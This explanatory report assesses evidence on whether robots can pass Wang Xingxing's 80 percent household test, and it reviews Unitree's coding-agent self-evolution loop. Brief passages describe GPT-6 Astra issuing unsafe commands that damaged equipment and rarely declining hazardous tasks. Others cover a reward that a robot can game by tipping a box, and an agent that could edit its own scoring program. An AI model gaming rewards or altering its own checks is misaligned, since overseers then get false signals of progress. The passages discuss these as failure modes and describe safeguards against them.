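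Brooks doubts that better sensors would be enough. Most robot models learn to turn current sensor readings directly into an action. He suspects that people follow a plan for handling an object and use touch to adjust the plan, so a robot might have to learn both the plan and how to adjust it. He bases this idea on experience and research on touch, and presents no robot that works this way.

### Predicting what will happen next

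World models could also help, by letting a robot predict the result of a movement before making it. According to 吴 and colleagues, Wang He of Galbot said at the August conference that vision-language-action models can learn only from data labelled with actions. World models can learn from huge amounts of video, he said, but they don't learn how many degrees each joint should turn. Galbot combines the two in what it calls a World Action Model, which the company says it defined in March 2025 and has tested on real robots.

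This remedy has the least published evidence of those proposed. Wang He gave no comparison of success rates, and Unitree once shelved its own world model because the results were poor. The idea makes most sense for problems a camera can see, such as which cup in a stack will fall. It would help less with grip, since a world model trained only on video could predict a successful lift for a cup that is about to slip.

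### Practice after pre-training

Gao Jiyang of Galaxea told the same conference that pre-training is far from enough and that robots also need reinforcement learning. He said that having several dozen robots practise at once and share what they learn could improve a model's precision from centimetres to millimetres and raise its success rate to 99.9%.

Imitation theory gives some reason to think practice helps. Simchowitz and colleagues' worst results apply to models that learn only from an expert's recordings. A robot that practises also learns from the situations its mistakes create, and can find out how its arm bends and its fingers slip. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct the input and output errors Wang described, at least for the objects the robot practises with.

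Gao gave no trial data for the 99.9% figure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. Thirty robots could do that in 100 attempts each, so a company with a fleet like Gao's could run the test and publish the results.

He was more cautious about the industry as a whole. He said robots are slower than people and can reliably handle only tasks that need centimetre precision, and that millimetre work still needs a technical breakthrough. This is compatible with his claim about reinforcement learning if he meant that robots can reach millimetre precision on a task they have practised, but not yet in general. He also agrees with Wang about where the difficulty lies, although both are company founders describing their own field.

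Gao measures generalisation by how long a robot takes to train. He said that post-training a robot for one long task takes about ten hours, and that the industry might cut this to one hour in 2027. For a household with 20 such tasks, that would reduce training from 200 hours to 20. The robot would still fail Wang's test, which allows no special preparation for a new home, but an owner might accept a few days of practice if the robot worked well afterwards.

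## How close are robots to passing today?

Nobody appears to have run the 80% test. Researchers have measured parts of it, such as whether a robot can do a task it has not trained for, follow an ordinary instruction or cope with a changed scene. On RoboDojo, one of the hardest and most varied sets of tasks, the best robot that has not trained on the tasks succeeds in about half of its attempts in simulation. Results on real hardware are mostly lower and come from far fewer attempts. Robots have reached 80% or more in some tests, but the tasks were few or simple, or the robot had trained for them or seen a demonstration.

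Much of the recent evidence comes from general-purpose models, especially GPT-6 Astra. Astra belongs to the model family that led Wang to shorten his forecast.

### GPT-6 at a simulated workbench

RoboDojo is a benchmark in which a two-armed robot works at a table. Its simulated part has 42 tasks, including stacking bowls, folding clothes, turning a key and sorting objects by type. A full evaluation runs each task 50 times with different layouts, for a total of 2,100 attempts. The tasks fall into five groups (generalisation, precision, long tasks, memory and open-ended instructions), and the headline success rate is the average of the five group averages.

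*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose model with no robot training could control this robot. At each turn, the model received pictures from three cameras and the positions of both arms, then gave a new position for one or both hands. Software with no learned component then moved the arms there. The success rate was 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.88% for GPT-5.5 with the same set-up, and 1.92% for DeepSeek-Flash in a shorter run of 420 attempts.

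At the time, the best of the 40 specialised models on RoboDojo's public leaderboard scored 19.34%. π0.5, a well-known VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, scored 6.91%. The comparison slightly favours GPT-6 Astra, which received a description of each task and its scoring stages that the specialised models did not.

GPT-6 Astra's results varied widely between task groups. It completed 38.7% of the memory tasks and about 31% of both the open-ended and the generalisation tasks, but only 8.3% of the long tasks and 4.0% of the precise ones. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, but never got a set of tubes into a rack. In one attempt at building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

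A month later, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, more than doubled its score when it controlled the robot by writing short programs instead of naming one hand position at a time (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026, *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*). A program could find an object, move the arm above it, close the gripper, check whether the fingers had stopped on something and try again if they had not. The model succeeded in 51.6% of another 2,100 attempts. Its success rate rose from 4.0% to 37.3% on precision tasks, the kind Wang considers hardest, and from 8.3% to 48.0% on long tasks.

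The programs may not fully explain the result. Si and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra a separate vision model that located and measured objects, and let it reason for longer before acting. But they left out the task descriptions that Zhang and colleagues had supplied. Specialised models had also improved in the meantime, and the best one on the leaderboard had reached 32.3% by 9 October.

The robot's success rate averaged 51.6% but varied widely between tasks. It completed three tasks in all 50 attempts and six tasks in none. It never pressed a button the requested number of times, although a specialised model did so in 96% of attempts. In a home, it would therefore fail at some chores every time, like the robot that never manages the ironing.

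These results test unseen tasks reasonably well because nobody had trained GPT-6 Astra on them, although Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that its training data included material about the benchmark. The results test unseen places much less well. In the generalisation group, where Si and colleagues' robot reached 45.8%, the room and table looked different in half the attempts, but the cameras, arms and table height stayed the same throughout, and the robot's software had their measurements in advance.

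Wang's test rules out special preparation, but researchers testing general-purpose models usually calibrate the cameras, measure the workspace and write notes about the robot's reach before the first attempt. That help matters for most of these tests, even though every room is in one sense new to a model with no robot training.

### Does a specialised model help?

A robot can also use both kinds of model at once. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested this on ten RoboDojo tasks, with five attempts at each. π0.5 proposed a series of movements, and GPT-6 Astra either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with a short correction. Together, the models completed 24 of 50 attempts (48%). GPT-6 Astra alone completed 13 (26%) from the same starting positions. Published results for π0.5 alone, reweighted to match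 these tasks, come to about 16%. In the combined runs, GPT-6 Astra supplied only 14.4% of the movement steps, and π0.5 supplied the rest.

With so few attempts, the 48% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The team also chose most of the tasks from those π0.5 does worst, which left more room for improvement. And this version of π0.5 had trained on RoboDojo's tasks, so the combined result does not show how well the pair would do on an unseen task.

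Galbot develops specialised models, so it has an interest in showing that robots still need them. But its report also includes a test in which adding π0.5 didn't help. The test used ten simpler single-arm tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, and neither model had trained on them. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 of 50 attempts alone and 46 with π0.5, while π0.5 alone completed 18. The general-purpose model therefore scored 98% on these tasks, compared with 26% on the harder set of ten.

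The team's tests in simulated kitchens give more direct evidence of how robots handle new tasks. A one-armed wheeled robot attempted 15 chores, five times each. The table gives the number of successes out of 25 attempts in each group.

| Kind of chore | π0.5 alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in π0.5's training | 13 | 7 | 13 |
| Multi-step, in π0.5's training | 3 | 4 | 7 |
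| Multi-step, new to π0.5 | 1 | 14 | 9 |

π0.5 went from 13 successes on familiar single-step chores to one on new multi-step chores. It would be easy to read this as a collapse in generalisation, but π0.5 completed only three of the multi-step chores it had trained on. Most of the fall could therefore come from the length of the chores. The clearer result is GPT-6 Astra's 14 successes on the new chores, since it did not depend on having trained for any of them. All the kitchen layouts came from the set that developers use for training, so for π0.5 this was a test of new chores in familiar kinds of kitchen.

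In a larger sample from the same collection of kitchen tasks, Si and colleagues also found that long chores were much harder. GPT-6 Astra's programs, which could call on a specialised model for some movements, completed 78 of 90 attempts at single-step chores (87%) but only 63 of 160 at multi-step ones (39%). Even these figures probably overstate how well a robot would do in a real kitchen, because the programs could read the simulator's signal that a task was finished. A real robot would have to judge for itself whether a cupboard door had closed, for example.

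### Simulated humanoids

None of those robots was a humanoid. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how well general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result is well short of 80%, even on tasks that the firm chose.

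The Galbot Team got a higher figure with a simulation of Unitree's own G1. The robot succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts (83%) at six tasks, which included bending to pick things up, carrying objects and passing a carton from one hand to the other. GPT-6 Astra chose what the body should do, and a pretrained controller handled balance and coordinated the limbs. Using a separate controller doesn't weaken the result, because most humanoids have a low-level controller of some kind and Wang's test allows any software.

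The more important limitation is that the robot had more preparation than it would get in a stranger's home, because GPT-6 Astra reviewed each trial and revised the written guidance for later ones. The scoring was also lenient in places. An attempt to pass the carton could count as a success even if the carton was unstable once the first hand let go.

A pretrained controller helped much less when the model had to work out the body's movements in detail. The Galbot Team had GPT-6 Astra specify how every joint should move on an obstacle course, and a pretrained controller carried out the movements. The model never reached the goal in five attempts, even with notes from the earlier ones. The last attempt lasted 30 seconds and required 250 calls to the model, each taking about 40 seconds. The team had to pause the simulated physics during each call, so the attempt took nearly three hours to compute.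 Anthropic had concluded in July 2026 that frontier models could not control humanoids without a pretrained controller, but on this course GPT-6 Astra failed even with one.

Humanlike hands are another difficulty. Most of the robots in these tests have simple grippers, which open and close like tongs. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated GR-1, a humanoid from the company Fourier with jointed fingers. Even with demonstrations, it succeeded in only 91 of 480 attempts (19%) at 24 tabletop tasks. The best specialised models trained on this robot's data reached about 60%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra joints partly explain the low score, because the model has to work out the position of every finger as well as the hand, but they could not confirm this because they did not test the same tasks with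 grippers.

### Real robots

Researchers have run far fewer trials on real machines, partly because a bad movement can break something. Zhang and colleagues halted their hardware tests after GPT-6 Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment, although nobody was hurt. Only one of the 33 attempts they kept (3%) was a complete success. They describe these attempts as a selective sample, so this is not a reliable estimate of the model's usual success rate. *王兴兴低估了AI，梁文锋开始重估机器人* (何安, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra also rarely declined hazardous tasks.

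*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest hardware comparison, covering nine general-purpose models. Each model controlled the same type of two-armed robot on six RoboDojo tasks, with 20 attempts per task and at most 40 actions per attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, at 48.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.13 points behind.

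Those scores include credit for partial progress, so they are not success rates. In one task, the robot had to put three objects in a small safe and close the lid. It earned 25% for each object and 25% for the lid, so a robot that never closed the safe could still score 75%. It also kept its credit if it later undid the work. Wang's test gives no partial credit, and Leet and colleagues say that full completion was relatively rare.

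The models did well on some tasks, and the five strongest stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. None of the nine models stood both bottles upright in any attempt, but the researchers had placed the bottles near the limit of the arms' reach. In other attempts, the robot bumped the safe shut too early or squeezed a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October, a rate that would take a score of 48% to 97% in less than two months. The improvement is real, but the trend is a poor way to predict when a robot will pass. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the doubling has to stop soon, and the last stages of a task are often the hardest. The trend also depends on a handful of record-setting models over a few months, and the last two records were almost equal.

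An earlier study had much better results on a similar robot. According to Leet and colleagues, Jia and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on eight versions of five tasks, including assembly, throwing objects at a target and folding towels. The model reached at least 80% in seven of the eight. It could write programs as well as command the arms directly, and an attempt could take tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. The results differ partly because the earlier study allowed longer attempts. Leet and colleagues found that models had often identified how to continue when they ran out of actions, and expected that allowing more actions would improve completion. Wang's test has no time limit, so it would allow the slower approach.

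Zhou and colleagues came closest to a real-world test of unseen tasks. They gave GPT-6 Astra five attempts at each of five tasks on a robot with a wheeled base, a torso and two arms. It succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 after one demonstration of a similar task.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
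| Pick up a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The second column adds up to exactly 80%, but it would not pass Wang's test because a demonstration is special preparation, the researchers chose the tasks, and they did not take the robot from home to home. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 61% to 91% with a demonstration and from about 23% to 59% without one. The result still matters for a possible product, because an owner might be willing to show a robot each chore once.

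Demonstrations may not help in general. On RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one example from a different layout of the same task. Its success rate over 340 matched attempts fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example used pictures and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description. In a separate simulated test by Zhou and colleagues, the model also did worse when shown only the first and last pictures, but its success rate rose from 64% to 86% when it was given pictures, written steps and recorded movements together. The format of the demonstration probably matters a great deal, and the 25 real attempts are too few to show whether demonstrations help in general.

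Speed is a problem throughout. Some attempts on Zhou and colleagues' real robot took about 20 minutes. In Leet and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Argon took more than eight minutes on average to complete each stage of a task. The fastest set-up took 1.1 minutes but cost $4.51 per stage. A robot could pass Wang's test at these speeds and still be too slow for simple requests, such as fetching a glass of water.

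### Changing the light, the camera or the wording

Wang's central complaint is that success rates drop when the scene changes. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulation for four general-purpose models. It tested them on simple tasks, such as picking up the object of a certain colour or size, then repeated the tasks with one thing changed at a time. The scores below are out of 100 and include partial credit.

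| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99 | 96 | 97 | 86 |
| New background and lighting | 84 | 80 | 81 | 78 |
| Camera moved | 85 | 86 | 77 | 72 |
| Poor image quality | 68 | 18 | 76 | 60 |
| Instruction reworded | 86 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Different starting pose | 79 | 83 | 84 | 80 |

Most of these changes lowered scores by 6 to 20 points. This is good evidence for the pattern Wang described, although it comes from general-purpose models, not the trained ones he had in mind. The drop from 99 to 86 when instructions were reworded is especially relevant to his test, because residents would phrase requests in their own way. It also suggests that a near-perfect score with a benchmark's own instructions overstates how well a model would follow ordinary speech.

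A new home would change several of these things at once. If new lighting, new wording and a new starting pose each reduced GPT-6 Astra's score by the same proportion together as they did separately, its score would fall from 99 to about 58. Nobody has measured the combined effect, which could be smaller if the changes cause the same attempts to fail. Even so, a robot could pass or nearly pass each of several separate checks and still do badly in an ordinary flat.

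All these tasks were fairly easy. On a harder set that included clearing a desk, opening a door, pouring and scooping popcorn, Huang and colleagues found that the four general-purpose models scored only 39 to 47, while leading specialised models scored 63 to 66. The general-purpose models scored between 5 and 20 for clearing the desk. They now have much less trouble understanding what someone wants than handling the objects.

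Navigation is also less of a problem. The Galbot Team had GPT-6 Astra search for types of object in simulated buildings, using one forward-facing camera and no map. It stopped at a suitable viewpoint in 28 of 50 searches in one collection of buildings and 41 of 50 in another. When given written directions, it reached the destination in 39 of 50 attempts on one set of routes and 46 of 50 on another. These are among the better tests of navigation in unfamiliar places, although the object searches often involved long detours and the model never had to pick anything up. In the tests with directions, stopping within three metres of the goal counted as success, so the model could succeed while still too far away to reach a cup.

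### Specialised models in homes and factories

The most direct attempt to test robots in unfamiliar homes is more than a year old. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence had two-armed robots on wheeled bases, running its π0.5 model, tidy kitchens and bedrooms in real homes that were absent from the training data. The model had been trained on the same kinds of chores in other homes. The company mainly reported how far the robots got through each chore, which can't be converted into the share of chores they finished.

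π0.5 has since done poorly on RoboDojo, even on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues list official results for 18 real-world tasks, on which π0.5 had a success rate of 12.8%. The best of the three specialised models they list, OpenWAM-α, had 24.4%. This doesn't mean that π0.5 became worse after 2025 or that the home tests were misleading. Tidying away dishes and inserting tubes require different levels of precision, and a model can generalise well between kitchens on chores that are forgiving.

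Physical Intelligence's later robots have done much more delicate household work, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist who devised these challenges said he had expected them to require force sensing. The company's robots did them with cameras alone, which is evidence that robots can do fine work without a sense of touch. But the robots learned each task after people had steered them through it hundreds of times, so the results don't show whether they could do whatever task a stranger asked for.

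The highest recent figure for a real humanoid has the same limitation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A factory's operator can specify the parts, the containers and where everything goes, and engineers can prepare the robot for that one job. The result supports what Wang said about fixed scenes, but it is little evidence of how the robot would score in an unfamiliar home.

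Larger independent evaluations don't measure how moving to new homes affects real robots' performance either. RoboArena depends much less on any one laboratory, but it is designed to compare models with one another. HomeLoop measures the effect of moving to new homes, but only in simulation.

### Why the scores can't be averaged

Averaging these results doesn't give a reliable estimate of how close robots are to 80%, because the average depends on the choice of tests. No selection so far matches what people would ask for at home. For GPT-6 Astra, the average of 22.5% and 51.6% on RoboDojo and 98% on the simple single-arm tasks is 57%. Adding the 19% from the GR-1 humanoid lowers it to 48%.

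The scores also measure different things. A success rate counts finished tasks, while a partial-credit score can be high for a robot that finishes almost none. Some robots received demonstrations, task descriptions or a signal that they had finished, and others did not. Weighting each test by its number of attempts would make a combined score less meaningful, because the largest tests are simulations. The 2,100 attempts behind Si and colleagues' 51.6% give a margin of error of about two points for RoboDojo's tasks, but that margin doesn't apply to homes because the sample includes none.

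Multiplying the scores doesn't work either. Fetching a cup requires both finding it and picking it up, and multiplying the 82% from the better set of object searches by the 40% from Zhou and colleagues' real robot gives 33%. That figure would be right only if both tests represented the home in question and the two kinds of failure were independent. They can be linked, because a dark, cluttered kitchen makes the cup harder to find and harder to grasp.

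Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the tasks and scoring stay the same. In these comparisons, GPT-6 Astra controls robots far better than GPT-5.5, long chores are much harder than short ones, and changes of scene still reduce performance substantially. The table shows how far the evidence covers each part of Wang's test.

| Part of the test | Measured | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
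| Unfamiliar place | π0.5's progress through familiar kinds of chore in new homes; object searches in simulated buildings, with 56% and 82% success (Galbot Team) | The share of real homes in which a robot completes 80% of its tasks |
| Unseen task | 51.6% in simulation (Si and colleagues); 10 of 25 attempts on a real robot (Zhou and colleagues) | Tasks that residents choose themselves |
| Plain instruction | Scores of 86 to 99 on simple simulated tasks, and 77 to 86 after rewording (Huang and colleagues) | Spoken requests from a large group of strangers |
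| Real hardware | An average score of 48.4%, with partial credit, on six tasks (Leet and colleagues) | Complete successes over hundreds of varied household tasks, without human help |
| Humanoid body | 61 of 100 attempts in simulation (Artificial Analysis); 96% on a known factory task (Google DeepMind) | A real humanoid's success rate in unfamiliar homes |
| All of these together | No published result | The 80 percent test itself |

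## Could AI that writes robot software shorten the wait?

In Wang's proposed self-evolution loop, a coding agent (an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs) would do much of the work that Unitree's engineers now do. Leiphone reports that he first presented the idea on 19 August, at a lunch after the share listing. On a slide the next day, he called it "Physical AI Robot Self-Evolution V1.0".

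Published experiments support part of the idea. Coding agents have taught real robot arms new tasks with about ten minutes of practice on the robot. Nobody has yet shown that this method produces a robot that can handle unfamiliar homes, and Unitree has published no results from its own version.

### How the loop works

According to the transcript on Sina, people first set the rules, constraints and tools, and add what they know from experience. A leading general-purpose model then searches for recent papers, research results and open-source code, and writes control code for the robot. The code goes through training and checks in simulation before it runs on a real robot. AI and people score the result, and the coding agent uses the scores to revise the code.

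In September Wang added that the loop would keep the versions that worked well, according to China Youth Daily's *宇树科技王兴兴：要完善人形机器人的"自我进化"能力* (2026). *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which a programming agent proposes a new version of a robot's tools and keeps it only if it passes validation. The underlying AI model stays the same, and only the code around it changes.

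Wang mostly presented a plan. He described a simple example of the loop but gave no success rates and no comparison with human engineers. He said coding agents already did quite well at programming simple reinforcement learning algorithms, which was the closest he came to reporting a result.

News reports differed on how far Unitree had got. China Daily wrote that AI models "could" do these things and that the benefits would follow "if successful". People's Daily Online's Japanese edition quoted Wang as saying that Unitree had already tested the code on real robots (*宇樹科技の王興興会長「フィジカルAIロボットの自己進化を推進中」*, 2026). Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so a translator could read his description of the procedure either way. The word "preliminary" on his slide supports the more cautious reading.

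### Teaching a robot to pick up a box

Suppose Unitree wants a humanoid to lift a cardboard box with both hands. The box is a 30 cm cube and weighs 3 kg. Engineers give the agent a simulator, the robot's joint limits and a maximum force. The agent writes code to find the box in the camera picture, and it writes a reward, which is the score that reinforcement learning uses to tell better attempts from worse ones. Its first version might be

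reward = 10 × height of the box's centre − distance from the hands to the box

The robot could score well on this by tipping the box onto one edge, which raises the centre from 15 cm to about 21 cm without lifting the box off the table. If the agent checks the simulated attempts, it can correct the mistake by rewarding the height of the lowest corner instead. The simulator can also test thousands of boxes of different sizes and weights to show whether the arms reach the box, whether they collide and whether the robot keeps its balance.

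But the simulator uses whatever friction value the agent gives it. By the same formula as for the cup, each hand must press with at least 37 newtons if the friction is 0.4, and 59 newtons if it is 0.25. If the agent assumed 0.4 and the real cardboard is closer to 0.25, code that presses with 45 newtons will lift every simulated box but drop the real one. Tests on the real robot may also show that the sides of the box bend, that its contents slide about or that shiny tape causes errors in the depth camera's readings.

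A dropped box doesn't show which of these went wrong. The agent could try each explanation in the simulator, see which one reproduces the fall, and then test fixes there, such as pressing harder or putting one hand underneath. It would need the real robot again only to try the best fix.

### From Eureka to real robots

Nvidia's Eureka (2023) automated the reward-writing step. The language model GPT-4 wrote a reward, a simulated robot trained on it, and GPT-4 revised the reward using statistics from the training. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The method depended on a simulator that could run thousands of attempts a minute.

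*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ran the loop on eight real two-armed robots, each with its own coding agent. People first helped the agents automate scoring each attempt and resetting the scene. Each scoring program needed a few minutes of example successes and failures. The agents then read papers, changed the training code and tested the results without human help. They reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie.

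But that figure allows eight retries. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight. The retries weren't independent, because the robot could respond to what had just gone wrong, and recovering from a fumble is a useful ability. But the figure is weak evidence of how often the robot succeeds on its first try.

The closest published experiment to Wang's loop is *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a project from Amazon and two universities. Its agent builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph and a description of the objects. In the simulation, it invents tasks, finds out what its code can't do and improves a shared collection of robot tools. It then gets five attempts on the real robot, about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, it corrects the simulator where needed and uses it to compare possible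 repairs.

Hu and colleagues compared this with four other methods on real two-armed robots. The table shows successes out of ten for each task.

| Method | Four plates into a tote | Fold a towel | Scan and store two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a program once, with no practice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Develop in simulation, then transfer | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Revise on the real robot (based on ENPIRE) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
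| Discover and reuse skills (based on ASPIRE) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SimEX | 10 | 8 | 8 |

SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts (87%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 95%. The best alternative succeeded in three. The comparison puts ENPIRE at a disadvantage because its robots normally practise for much longer than five attempts, so the result mainly shows how much robot time simulation can save.

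This is strong evidence that an agent can learn a difficult task quickly without demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about the 80 percent test, because the researchers tested the robot at the same workstation where it had practised each task. The arms also stood on a fixed base, whereas a humanoid has to stay upright while lifting a box.

Writing a program in advance also avoids the long pauses that occur when a general-purpose model chooses a robot's every movement. SimEX needed one call to the model, lasting about 30 seconds, before each task. When Hu and colleagues had the model choose each action during the task instead, the robot spent over 50 times longer waiting than moving, and it never finished in the time allowed. However, *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), which compared the two approaches on real robots, found situations in which a fixed program still needed the agent's help.

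### Do the results support Wang's reasons?

Wang's first reason for building the loop was that it would improve whenever general-purpose models did. Hu and colleagues found some support for this on seven simulated barcode-scanning tasks. SimEX's success rate rose from 67% to 82% when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.5 as the coding agent and nothing else in the method changed. Unitree could get a similar gain without collecting any new robot data.

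Most of the benefit came from combining a strong model with a good way to practise. None of the four models that Hu and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 1% of attempts when they wrote a program once, without practice. Without the simulated tasks they invented themselves, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 (11% against 13%).

His second reason was that the loop could use more kinds of data. In Leiphone's version of the speech, he says people process data by hand very inefficiently. He also complained about wasted data when he spoke at Wuzhen. An agent that reads logs could plausibly find useful failures no engineer has time to review. The experiments don't test this directly, because they mostly use data the agents collected for the task they were working on. Unitree could test it by giving an agent its old factory recordings and measuring whether the next robot learns faster.

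The third reason was that skills would accumulate as more robots went to work. 金融界's *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”最快2到3年 最慢5到10年到来* (2026) reports that Wang expected more real robots to speed up data collection and improvement, and the skills to grow into a large "ecosystem". Some evidence suggests that skills carry over from one task to another. Xiao and colleagues' agents wrote notes on what they had learned from inserting pins, and other agents used those notes to seat a graphics card in a motherboard with a high success rate.

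*EmbodiedEvo* (2026) tested whether stored experience helps in a new scene. A coding agent practised each RoboDojo task in one simulated scene and saved reusable code and written lessons. New agents then used these in new scenes and succeeded in 37.82% of attempts. That was higher than any officially verified result on the benchmark, though below the 51.6% that Si and colleagues reported for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were the same ones the first agent had practised, so the result covers only half of what Wang's test requires.

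New code can also break skills a robot already has. A change that helps it lift boxes, for example, may stop it from picking up plates. To prevent this, SimEX keeps a bank of tasks it has already solved and tests new code on a sample of them. Removing this check caused one of the largest drops in performance among the changes Hu and colleagues tried. Each new skill also adds to the tasks that later versions could break.

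### Where simulation and scoring go wrong

All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested learned to push the T-shaped block in simulation. Two of them failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movement varied between attempts. Hu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they moved their agent's tools to a simulator with different physics. The success rate started near zero, then rose sharply after one attempt and one repair. So a rough simulator can still be useful if the agent can correct it.

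Attempts on a real robot are slow, however. At two minutes each, as in SimEX, one robot would need more than 33 hours for 1,000 attempts, which Eureka's simulator could run in under a minute. Real attempts are also risky. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president of the humanoid maker AgiBot, said in July 2026 that a single failure could mean losing parts or even a whole robot, according to Wallstreetcn's *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* (2026). Xiao and colleagues limited this risk by setting a safe area and range of movement, and counted any attempt that went beyond them as a failure. A humanoid would also need protection from falls, and repeated practice would wear out its gears and fingers even if nothing went wrong.

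*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) attributes much of coding agents' success to the medium they work in. A coding agent can run a test, get a clear result and start again from the same point. After a robot drops a box, a person or a machine has to decide whether the attempt failed, pick up the box and put it back. A person still did this between attempts in Hu and colleagues' real-robot tests. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) describes automating these steps as a substantial part of building a coding-agent system for robots.

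Scoring a robot's attempts accurately is difficult. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested AI-written rewards on recordings of a real robot doing tasks such as picking up a cube. Rewards that a language model wrote without help scored successful attempts higher than failed ones only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method, which gave the model more guidance, raised this to about 97%. AI can therefore write good rewards for real robots, but a loop that used the unaided ones would get almost no useful information from its tests.

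Even an accurate score can mislead if the agent tries many versions and keeps the best. Suppose it writes 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 50%, and tests each one five times. There is a 47% chance that at least one will succeed all five times. The agent would keep that version as an improvement, although it is no better than the others. Testing the chosen version again guards against this. Hu and colleagues froze the robot's tools before measuring their success rate, and Xiao and colleagues required 50 successes in a row for pin insertion.

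The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own scoring, since editing the scoring program may be easier than improving the robot. Xiao and colleagues locked their scoring program before the agents began improving the robots' movements. And a single score can hide trade-offs. *PyRUA-REAL* found that when agents revised programs for eight real tasks, the revisions involved trade-offs between completing the task, speed and accurate placement. People would have to decide how many more misplaced cups they would accept for a faster robot.

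### Ten thousand test robots

In November Wang said robotics companies, including Unitree, had fallen behind developers of large AI models in automated self-improvement. Yicai reported that at Wuzhen on 4 November he said leading model companies had, in a sense, already built internal loops in which AI collected data and did the training while people did a little of the scoring. The next day, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai, he said using 10,000 robots for testing would be "entirely manageable in terms of cost and technology". He expected the automated loop to speed up "like a snowball", according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026).

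The purchase cost seems manageable. At the G1's starting price of 99,000 yuan, 10,000 robots would cost 990 million yuan, and Unitree would pay less than retail for its own machines. That many robots would be nearly twice the number of humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025.

Running them would be harder. If each robot made one attempt every two minutes for eight hours a day, the fleet would make 2.4 million attempts daily. If people reset every scene, taking a minute each time, Unitree would need 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Scoring at five seconds per attempt would take about 400 more. Wang told the Wuzhen audience that scoring and setting goals were now the most valuable things people did in the loop, and that AI would learn their standards as it improved. With 10,000 robots, AI would have to do nearly all the scoring, so its reliability would matter far more than the price of the robots.

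A large fleet could quickly detect small improvements. To tell reliably whether a new version succeeds 82% of the time rather than 80%, Unitree would need about 6,000 attempts with each version. One robot would take 400 hours to make all these attempts, but 10,000 robots could make them in a few minutes. The fleet would also produce a lot of data. Yao estimated that the industry might need 100 million hours of data before robots could do common tasks out of the box. At eight hours a day, 10,000 robots would record that much in about three and a half years.

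But learning doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of robots. When Xiao and colleagues went from one robot to eight, the time to learn the block-pushing task fell from about five hours to two, and pin insertion fell from over an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The agents spent more time reading each other's work, so each robot was idle for longer, and total AI computation rose faster than the number of robots. If the block-pushing pattern continued up to 10,000 robots, which nobody has tested, the fleet would learn that task only about 58 times as fast as one robot. Unitree would probably get more from the fleet by giving the robots different tasks.

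### How much time could it save?

The loop can shorten Wang's forecast only as far as the work it speeds up is what causes the delay. If a share s of development time goes on work that AI can do, and AI does it k times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose programming and simulation take 60% of the time and real-robot testing takes 40%. Making the first part ten times as fast would make the whole process only about 2.2 times as fast, and even if that part were instant, the process would be only 2.5 times as fast. These shares are only an illustration, since Unitree hasn't published its own. The example explains why Wang wants both the coding agents and the test robots, because the robots would speed up the real-world testing that the agents can't.

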